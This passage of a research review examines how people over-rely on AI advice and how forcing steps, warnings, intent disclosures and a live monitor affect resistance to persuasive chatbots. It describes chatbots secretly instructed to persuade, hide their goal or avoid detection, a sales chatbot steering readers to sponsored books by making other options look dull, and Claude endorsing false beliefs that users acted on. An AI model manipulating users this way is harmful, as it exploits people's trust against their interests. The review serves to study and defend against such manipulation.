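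The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove, averaged over the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing had a smaller effect on the complete decision, which included the replacement. Participants copied the AI's whole wrong answer 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

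Across all questions, forcing did not make people more accurate. It may have led them to reject some good advice along with the bad. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right:

- advice shown at once: 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 72% = 56%
- forcing designs: 0.25 × 27% + 0.75 × 67% = 57%

A fall of five points, worked out from rounded averages, could be chance. But it illustrates a general condition. Suppose that a share *w* of the advice is wrong, and that forcing raises accuracy by *g* when the advice is wrong and lowers it by *l* when the advice is right. It then improves accuracy overall only if

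*wg* > (1 − *w*)*l*.

With *g* = 19 points and *l* = 5 points, *w* must exceed 5/24, or about 21%. If an AI is usually right, making people stop before every piece of advice may do more harm than good. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

They found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment does not show whether people need to commit to an answer or only need time. Su and colleagues tested these separately in an essay experiment. By their measure, text copied from the chatbot made up 47% of the average essay when the chatbot would generate text from the start. The share was 27% when writers first had to state a position and a supporting point, and 25% when the chatbot unlocked on a timetable. A delay therefore seemed to reduce copying as much as required reasoning did.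 However, 34 of the 94 writers in the timetable group submitted their essays before the chatbot unlocked, 14 of them because of a software fault, so they had less text to copy.

### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings support this only in part. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than advice shown immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not report significantly less trust in them or desire to use them. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that the people who liked and trusted the AI least made the best decisions when it was wrong. These correlations may not be due to the designs, since someone who distrusts AI in general might give low ratings and reject bad advice under any design.

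The benefit also seemed to depend on need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers measured it with four questions and split participants into high and low halves. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct decisions from 2% to 11% in the high half. In the low half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

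This is weaker evidence of unequal benefit than it appears. Both halves got much better at picking the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half. The high half started out following wrong advice about the ingredient more often (77% against 50%), so they had more room to improve. The researchers also analysed each half separately, so they did not directly test whether forcing helped one more than the other.

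*AI Watchdog* cites another experiment, in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing may have made people defer to the AI more.

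The difficulty of checking the advice may explain part of the difference. Someone who doubts the AI's advice about a meal can look at the photograph again, but a psychiatric case may contain nothing that settles whether the patient will become violent. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. If the filter buyer can check the claim about lead only by paying a laboratory, making her stop and think may change little.

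### More time with the advice

The 30-second wait came before the advice, whereas Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied the effect of giving people more time to decide after they have seen the AI's answer. They focused on anchoring, the tendency to start from a number or answer already in view and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop once they reach something plausible.

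Their model treats a decision as a combination of prior belief, evidence and the AI's advice. In a simplified form, the odds a person gives to the AI's recommendation are

odds = *P* × *E* × *A*^*β*,

where *P* is the odds beforehand, *E* is the effect of the person's own evidence and *A* is how much the advice should change the odds. Someone who gives the advice its proper weight has a *β* of 1, and someone who anchors on it has a higher *β*.

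Suppose the filter buyer starts with even odds that she needs a filter (*P* = 1). Her pipes are new, which should cut the odds to a third (*E* = 1/3), while the chatbot's recommendation should double them (*A* = 2). With *β* = 1, the odds are 2/3, a 40% chance, so she decides against it. With *β* = 2, they are 4/3, a 57% chance, so she buys the filter although the evidence is the same.

In the first experiment, more time reduced anchoring, and people departed from the AI's answer more often when it was wrong. But extra time had little effect on the bat-and-ball problem. One possible reason is that the wrong answer in the experiment came from the AI, so participants could still compare it with their own evidence, whereas the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem is the person's own first thought.

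In a second experiment, the researchers compared ways of dividing limited time between decisions. Giving people more time when the AI's confidence was low, and telling them it was low, helped them reject wrong answers. Overall accuracy was about the same however the time was divided. A sales chatbot that confidently makes a false claim would not give the buyer this low-confidence signal.

Nor does spending longer on advice necessarily lead people to use it better. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made sure that many participants got bad advice. One group saw the plain advice, and the others saw it in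 one of three altered forms:

- with a reminder to verify the information
- with uncertain words highlighted
- without the final answer, so that participants had to work it out from the chatbot's reasoning

To measure how well people used the advice, Bo and colleagues divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice that they followed. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often. On the logic questions, the results were:

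| Form of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Removing the answer and highlighting uncertain words made people reject significantly more bad advice, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often. The trade-off was clearer with the jars. When participants had to finish the calculation themselves, the share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored bad advice rose from 15% to 43%.

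Participants spent much longer on advice without a final answer. In the jar task, they spent nearly twice as long relative to their first attempt. The reminder took hardly any extra time, yet it was the only change that significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions (p = 0.04). The researchers compared this ratio twelve times, so a single result at that level could easily be chance. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

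People did not seem to notice when they had used the advice badly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they followed bad advice or rejected good advice than after they made the right decision. A buyer's certainty after a pause may therefore be a poor sign of whether the pause helped.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Chatbots now often produce a plan and a long draft, which take more effort to check than a single answer. In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered questions about the plan, then rated the work again and gave written feedback.

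One group had to identify what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. Participants who were asked that question accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only compared with the "what if" group, which accepted it most often. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The "what if" question may have made people worse at spotting faults, but participants considered it more helpful than the question about assumptions.

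The statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants ranks the four groups' accuracy in exactly the opposite order from the raw results. It links the question about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no question. It also reverses the raw results for the tasks, with higher accuracy on faulty plans than on sound ones. An analysis that accidentally counted inaccurate feedback as accurate would produce both reversals, and in that case the model would support the question about assumptions. As the results stand, the experiment is weak evidence on whether the question improves or reduces accuracy.

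### How writers adapted to six frictions

In a study reported in August 2026, Chen and Gero looked at what people do when a chatbot becomes harder to use. The 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and six with chatbots that each had a different friction. Later they tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

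| What the friction required or changed | Rise in felt ownership (five-point scale) | Better recall | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot only asked questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Users wrote at least 20 words and got back about half as many | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| The chatbot gave one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Users moved a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 1.21 | Yes | No |
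| Users drafted their own answer before the chatbot replied | 1.04 | No | No |
| Users held down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 | Yes | No |

With the ordinary chatbot, participants rated their ownership of the text at 2.00 on average and took about three minutes. All six frictions increased workload, time and the sense of ownership. On average, writing with any of them took longer than writing without AI.

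Of the six, drafting an answer first is the closest to the "deciding first" design, and it was the only one that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that even after people contributed an idea, the chatbot gave them nearly finished text to adopt. The filter buyer might likewise write down what she needs, then accept the chatbot's reasons without much thought. But remembering a text is different from judging it, and this study did not test whether people noticed errors.

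Some participants adapted in ways that kept them involved. When the chatbot gave only one sentence at a time, they asked for a thesis, then a claim, then evidence, and sent about six prompts instead of two. Others offered their own ideas earlier and asked the chatbot to develop them. When replies were hard to view, people asked for shorter ones or wrote the paragraph themselves.

Others found ways around the friction. One participant reached the 20-word minimum by adding long strings of repeated letters, and another by pasting the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts. A shop that asks customers to explain why they need a filter could face the same problem, because a customer can paste in the reasons the chatbot just gave her.

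The same friction could also help one person and frustrate another. Some participants found the chatbot's questions useful for developing an argument, but one who had already chosen a position wanted information to support it and found further questions annoying. Many participants wanted to turn frictions on and off to suit the task, but a buyer who is already convinced may also find them annoying and would have little reason to leave them on.

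### From wrong answers to changed preferences

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, such as which ingredient had the most carbohydrate or which plans had faults, so they could count how often people accepted bad advice. If a chatbot leads the filter buyer to care more about pure water, there may be no right answer to check against. A forcing step that makes her agree with the chatbot less could protect her from manipulation or keep her from learning something useful, and researchers couldn't tell which from the drop in agreement alone.

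The AI in these experiments was also not designed to steer people's choices for an operator's benefit. Its mistakes were accidental or planted by the researchers. An operator that wants to sell filters can instruct its chatbot to recommend them whether or not the customer needs one. That raises *w*, the share of advice that is bad for the customer, and makes forcing more worthwhile. But the operator can also have the chatbot favour claims that customers find hard to check, which lowers *g*, the improvement that forcing brings when the advice is bad. *AI Watchdog* reports no known earlier test of cognitive forcing against a manipulative chatbot in a conversation of several turns.

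Felt ownership is another reason for caution. It is desirable when someone is writing an essay, but it could lead people to defend a belief that a chatbot has planted, as they defended their own wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem. A chatbot that only asks questions could therefore help a customer examine a claim, or lead her to regard a sales pitch as her own idea.

Deciding first could still be useful when there is no correct answer to check against, because it leaves a record. If the buyer writes before the conversation that she wants to spend at most $100, the shop can show her the note when she is about to pay $900. She can see that her preference has changed and ask herself why. She cannot learn from the note whether the change is an improvement, and a chatbot that can read the note could tailor its sales pitch to it.

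Researchers could also test persuasion using a choice with a known right answer, by offering the same water filter at two prices and instructing the chatbot to promote the more expensive one. Anyone who bought it would be making a mistake, whatever they thought about water. If half the participants had to write down what they wanted before the conversation, researchers could compare the two halves to see whether deciding first protects people from a plainly bad purchase. The test would not show whether deciding first helps when the more expensive filter does produce purer water and the chatbot has changed how much the customer cares about purity.

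## Warnings before and during a conversation with a persuasive chatbot

Reading a few lines of warning would take the filter buyer less effort than writing down what she wants before the conversation. The warning gives her little time to think, but she may learn something new about the chatbot from it.

### Recognising a persuasion attempt

Persuasion knowledge is what people know about how and why others try to influence them. According to a 1994 model by the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, people resist more when they recognise a persuasion attempt. The filter buyer may ask the chatbot how lead harms the body if she takes it for a neutral adviser, but if she knows that the shop has told it to sell filters, she may ask where the lead reading came from and whether a cheaper filter would do.

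A warned user might also resist a chatbot's arguments because she dislikes being pushed, which psychologists call reactance. Reactance can reduce the effect of good arguments as well as bad ones, whereas scrutiny should mostly reduce the effect of bad ones.

A warning should help most when the persuader's purpose is not already obvious. Customers know that a car dealer wants to sell them a car, but a chatbot's purpose can be harder to see. In the moral-judgement experiment, participants found the chatbot that tried to change their moral judgements about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the influence, although similar ratings of the two chatbots are only indirect evidence.

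### An AI label and a disclosed purpose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, supposedly on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions, taken from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, were to persuade with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

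Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about what each person had seen beforehand:

| Group | What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | A card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 points |
| Intent disclosure | The same label, plus the position the chatbot would argue for and its instructions, including the one to hide its goal | 6.3 points |

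The label made practically no difference, although 98% of the people who were shown it remembered it afterwards. They already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. Among people who were shown no label, 98% also said they had talked to one, and 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The intent disclosure roughly halved the shift. A forced pause cannot explain this, because both cards stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, though the longer one probably took longer to read. People who saw the disclosure were more aware than the label group that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, and they reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more. During the chat, 15.5% of them openly disagreed at least once, compared with 7.5% of the label group. They were not significantly angrier, which suggests scrutiny more than reactance.

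Some of the difference may come from what people were willing to report. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind may not want to admit that it succeeded. A purchase or a donation would be a better test, because it costs the participant money.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured opinions only once after the conversation, so the disclosure's later effect is unknown. If both groups kept 40% of their shift after a month, as in the earlier example based on GPT-4o, the shifts would be about 5.0 points without the disclosure and 2.5 points with it. The disclosure would still have halved the influence, but the difference would be only 2.5 points.

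The disclosure combined several facts, and the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Learning that the chatbot was told to hide its goal may have made people warier than learning its position did. Disclosure might have a smaller effect for a shop's chatbot that had no such instruction.

### A general warning about chatbots

Unlike an intent disclosure, a general forewarning does not require anyone to find out what a particular chatbot has been told to do. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some people that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

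In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with a chatbot, and in another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The general warning alone reduced it by 46%.

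Some people in the second experiment received a more specific warning, which also told them which answer the chatbot was instructed to argue for. This added no detectable protection. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, but each estimate has a margin of error of more than three points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference.

The warning almost certainly helped, but "half" may be too high. Opinions shifted by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, and the warning reduced that shift by an average of 2.1 points, or about a quarter.

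The gap between a quarter and a half comes partly from how Orchinik and Rand combined their results. They calculated a percentage for each topic in the second experiment, where each group had only about 27 people per topic. If the unwarned group for a topic happened to shift a lot, the warning seemed to remove a large share of the shift. That percentage also got more weight in the average, because dividing by a larger shift makes an estimate look more precise.

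A quarter is a rough estimate too, because the two averages weight the experiments differently. It could be too low, since part of the 8.4 points was probably the usual drift towards the middle of the scale, which no warning could have prevented.

In the earlier example, the chatbot raised the filter buyer's interest from 45 to 55, and she buys only above 50. A warning that removed half of the rise would leave her at 50 and prevent the purchase, but if it removed only a quarter, she would be at 52.5 and would still buy.

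### Warnings while the chatbot is talking

A customer warned before a conversation may have forgotten the warning by the time the chatbot recommends a $900 filter. *AI Watchdog* compared briefings before a conversation with warnings during it. In the experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or describing one brand more warmly than another. For some participants, a separate program monitored the chat and made a cartoon dog bark when it detected a tactic.

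The five groups had 30 people each. The table shows how often they followed the recommendations that came with a manipulative tactic.

| Help | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

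Only the warning that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect compared with no help (p = 0.004). One tactic promoted a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning.

It is tempting to conclude that the written reply weakened the warning. But when one group differs significantly from the control group and another does not, the two may still not differ from each other. The direct comparison between the two warning groups was not significant (p = 0.194). The averages and the spread within each group give these approximate 95% confidence intervals:

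- dismissable warning compared with no help: 18.0 points lower (8 to 28 points lower)
- warning with a reply compared with no help: 8.7 points lower (18 lower to 1 higher)
- warning with a reply compared with the dismissable warning: 9.3 points higher (1 lower to 20 higher)

The compulsory reply may have cancelled most of the warning's benefit, or it may have made no difference. The experiment would have needed about 73 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9.3 points.

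Both the dismissable warning and the version with a compulsory reply named the suspected tactic and asked people to reconsider the exchange. The comparison therefore tests whether having to write an answer adds anything to a request to reflect, not whether reflection itself helps.

Persuasion knowledge does not easily explain the result either. People could flag any message they found manipulative, yet 80% flagged none of the scripted ones, and those who got the dismissable warning did not report more awareness of manipulation afterwards. They may simply have avoided whatever triggered the warning. An experimenter could test this by showing the warning for good recommendations as well. If people rejected those just as often, the warning would be prompting them to refuse without helping them judge the advice.

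### Separating information from reflection

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more demanding preparation. In an interactive tutorial, people played a language model in training. They chose the next word or the better answer and watched their score change, and some examples showed how models persuade and manipulate. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no stated cause, or promoted certain hotels.

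Compared with the video, the tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42% (confidence interval 4% to 65%). If a chatbot persuaded half of the people who watched the video, it would persuade about 37% of those who did the tutorial (0.58/1.58 ≈ 0.37).

These experiments changed different things:

| Comparison | What differed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: intent disclosure or AI label | Facts about the chatbot's purpose, with the same minimum wait | Information |
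| Orchinik and Rand: general warning or none | Facts about chatbots, and a little reading time | Mainly information |
| *AI Watchdog*: dismissable warning or none | An alert and a request to reconsider | Information and reflection together |
| *AI Watchdog*: compulsory reply or dismissable warning | Having to write an answer | The added effort |
| Fan and colleagues: tutorial or video | What people learned and how actively they learned it | Information and effort together |

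The evidence is strongest for giving people information, but information may work by making them reflect. The people who saw the intent disclosure argued back more, presumably because they had a reason to. None of these experiments tested asking people to think without giving them new facts. An experimenter could add a group that spends the same ten seconds on the question "What might this chatbot be leaving out?", without learning anything about the chatbot's instructions.

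### Warned people who still changed their minds

Forewarning does not always work. Teng and colleagues cite research on a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a social issue. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty and felons' right to vote. Those who saw the biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" when they warned people about the bias before or after the task.

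The form of the influence is a more likely reason the warnings failed than their generality, since Orchinik and Rand's warning was general too. A chatbot that argues for a policy gives people claims they can dispute, whereas an autocomplete suggestion completes their own sentence. If they accept it, the opinion looks like their own words, and most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. The bat-and-ball experiments showed that people defend answers they have produced themselves. A warning might therefore protect the filter shop's buyer less if the chatbot offered ready-made replies such as "Yes, I'm worried about lead" than if it made an open sales pitch.

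People may also find it hard to resist a suggestion while it is on the screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with the help of a biased AI. In two of them, warnings that the AI could be wrong made people follow its bad advice less. In the third, people followed the bad advice despite the warning, but they copied the AI's bias less when they later worked alone.

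### Warnings that block accurate persuasion

A warning that makes people reject false claims may also make them reject true ones. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so the intent disclosure halved the effect of mostly true information. This does not show that the disclosure left people worse informed, because true claims can still be misleadingly one-sided.

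Warnings do clearer harm when the chatbot is correcting a mistake. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade participants of the economists' view without deceiving them. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. This warning reduced the correction by 23%, and a stronger version that also linked the head of OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, to that party reduced it by 28%.

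Republicans read a warning that the chatbot leaned left, and Democrats read one that it leaned right, although both groups talked to the same model. The warnings appeared to work on both groups. A warning can therefore make people resist persuasion even if it is inaccurate, and a political party could use one to keep its supporters from believing accurate information. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more, much like those who saw the intent disclosure in the British experiment. People who argue back are thinking about the subject, but they may be looking for ways to keep a mistaken belief.

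However, evidence can still persuade people who have been warned. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that people believed. Telling 132 of them beforehand that it would try to change their minds did not substantially weaken its effect. The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a warning that halved the chatbot's effect, so it would probably have detected a warning effect as large as the one in Britain. Only instructing the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments made it much less effective. The chatbot's purpose may also have been obvious without a warning, since it was contradicting what people had just told it.

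As with cognitive forcing, whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how much of the persuasion is bad. A warning that blocks good and bad advice equally has *g* = *l* in the earlier condition, *wg* > (1 − *w*)*l*, so it helps only if *w* is above one half, meaning that most of the advice is bad. That might be true of the filter shop's chatbot, but probably not of one that a health service uses to encourage vaccination. For a general-purpose chatbot, a warning would need to make people more selective, and these experiments do not show that it does. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's overall trust in AI, but they did not test how the warned group responded to accurate corrections.

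### Warnings that people see every day

In all of these experiments, people encountered the warning in a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that habituation, the weakening of a response with repeated exposure, could make their disclosure less effective, as repetition seems to have done with Twitter's prompt.

Frequent false alarms would probably speed this up. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people in the dismissable-warning group saw about 13 warnings in 28 messages, about four of them at points where the script contained no manipulation. The security research that *AI Watchdog* cites suggests two partial remedies. Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, and people are less likely to ignore warnings that appear at a natural break in a task. For example, the filter shop could show its disclosure when the customer opens her basket rather than while she is typing a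 question.

A warning that appears on every chatbot, however it is designed, cannot help people tell a manipulative chatbot from an honest one. It can still remind them that chatbots may be biased, but only an intent disclosure, which differs from one chatbot to the next, can show them which conversations need more care.

### Who writes the disclosure

How well an intent disclosure works depends on the information in it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's real instructions because they had chosen them. The filter shop could write "Our assistant helps you find the right filter", which may be true but leaves out the instruction to stress health risks. A "Sponsored" label may also give too little information, since *AI Watchdog* cites a shopping experiment in which such labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

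Article 50's duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI does not solve this problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a duty to disclose intent, with checks on whether the disclosure is true. They model this on the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data to target people, to explain how. That regulation does not cover chatbots. An auditor could compare a shop's notice with the chatbot's instructions, but if the bias came from the model's training, the instructions would not reveal it.

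Operators have a reason to make disclosures vague. In the British experiment, people who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. If the law required full disclosure, the prospect of this reaction could deter operators from using such methods. A shop that had to publish an instruction to frighten customers about lead might remove the instruction, which would protect even customers who never read the notice.

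A monitor independent of the shop, like the barking dog, would not rely on the shop's honesty. But it would have to read the whole conversation, and its users would have to trust whoever ran it. The dismissable warning changed people's choices without making them report more awareness of manipulation, so a rival filter company that ran the monitor could use the same dog to steer customers away from good advice.

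## Second thoughts after an AI-influenced choice

If the filter buyer ignores a warning and buys the filter anyway, her remaining protection is the chance to change her mind. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how people use that chance once they learn that a chatbot tried to steer them.

### Steering readers towards sponsored books

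In the experiment, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored, so those books were no better than the rest on average. Without any promotion, people should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and the others asked a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. After choosing, everyone could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

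| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning of the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot with secret instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
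| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to avoid detection | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot said they noticed any bias.

The warning and label lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so they may have prevented nearly a third of the steering or none of it. The researchers also ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less reliable. The intent disclosure in the British experiment had a clearer effect, perhaps because it quoted the chatbot's instructions.

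### One dollar or the book

Across the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, 461 of 1,207 people kept their book at first. After learning about the promotion, 73 of them took the dollar, while 11 people who had taken the dollar now wanted the book. The number choosing the book therefore fell by 62, or about one in seven.

Whenever people have to answer twice, some switch. In the search group, 10 of the 133 people who had first kept their book gave it up, and 5 people switched the other way. The share keeping their book fell by a net 1.2 points, compared with about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

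One in seven may be too low for the people the chatbot steered, because it covers everyone in those groups, including the 574 who had picked a book that was not sponsored and had less reason to reconsider. If people at first kept sponsored and other books equally often, about 242 of the 461 keepers had a sponsored one. If the entire net loss came from those 242, it was about one in four of them (62/242 ≈ 26%). Even then, most of them kept a book they now knew a chatbot had promoted.

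Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created genuine conviction. Their evidence is that people in the persuasion groups kept their books at least as often as people who had used the search page. But the offer only tested whether a book was worth more than a dollar to its owner. Suppose a reader would have valued one book at $1.80, but the chatbot talked her into another that she values at $1.20. She would refuse the dollar either way, although the steering cost her 60 cents. She would notice the loss only if she compared the two books again.

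This comparison is especially important because of how the chatbot persuaded people. People chose the sponsored book more often when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The models generated these tactics rather than being assigned them, so the link may not be causal. But if the chatbot persuaded people by making the other books look dull, offering cash for the chosen book would not undo that.

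It is also unclear why people gave up their books. Those who had seen the warning and labels already knew that the chatbot promoted some books, yet they changed their minds as often as those who had not. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people learned more from the full explanation than from the labels. The researchers also attribute the changes of mind to reactance, and someone who gives up a book out of annoyance has not necessarily decided that it is a bad book.

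The test gave people new information but no time to reflect on it. They received the second offer as soon as they had read the explanation, and the whole session typically took 11 minutes. A stronger experiment would have people choose again from the same catalogue, with neutral descriptions, some at once and others the next day. It would tell only half of each group about the steering. This would show whether a delay has any effect on its own and what it adds when people also get the information.

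The result is hard to apply to a $900 filter because some differences make reconsidering more likely and others make it less likely. The buyer has far more money at stake than the readers did, which gives her more reason to reconsider. But the readers learned exactly which products the chatbot had promoted and were asked in the survey to choose again, while the buyer may never learn about the shop's instructions and has to arrange the return herself.

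### Advice that people had weeks to reconsider

Personal advice often leaves more time for second thoughts, because people cannot change their diet or confront their manager during the conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked people through such a period in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

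In one study, 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their own health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% answered a second survey. Among those who had discussed personal questions, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot also tended to make suggestions.

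Most people acted on the chatbot's advice despite having weeks away from the conversation. They may not have needed stopping, because a separate program checked every message and replaced those it considered harmful, and a later review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. Some people would also have taken the same steps without the chatbot, though people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. The figures on what people did are self-reported.

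People can reject advice when they can see that it is weak. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. A delay is less likely to prompt second thoughts when the advice sounds reasonable and the user has no other reason to doubt it.

It would help if people were more cautious about advice that is hard to reverse. Luettgau and colleagues had language models rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the advice in each conversation was, and combined the ratings into a measure of stakes. More than 60% of people followed the advice even when the stakes were high. The best estimate was that people followed high-stakes advice a little less often, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers' conclusion that people did not adjust their reliance to the stakes is therefore slightly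 too strong.

Following the advice brought no lasting advantage in well-being. People who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the control group on a combined measure of mood and well-being immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported larger improvements than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. In every group, roughly 6% to 8% had noticeably worsened on short screening questions for depression or anxiety.

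Luettgau and colleagues asked whether following the advice had made people feel better, so these results do not show whether people regretted following it. Someone can feel no better without wishing they had acted differently. But people have little reason to look back at the conversation when the outcome is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

### Regret in real conversations

Some people reconsider a choice after an AI has influenced it, and a few tell the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer. To protect privacy, the team used language models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

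Researchers looked for conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, then for signs that it had. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600).

In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped to write. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some reported that the other person had blocked or rejected them.

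Another group of about 50 cases involved false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, such as elaborate theories about surveillance. Users had acted on these beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements. Some had lost money or faced legal trouble. Yet most users still expressed these beliefs, and few said they regretted what they had done.

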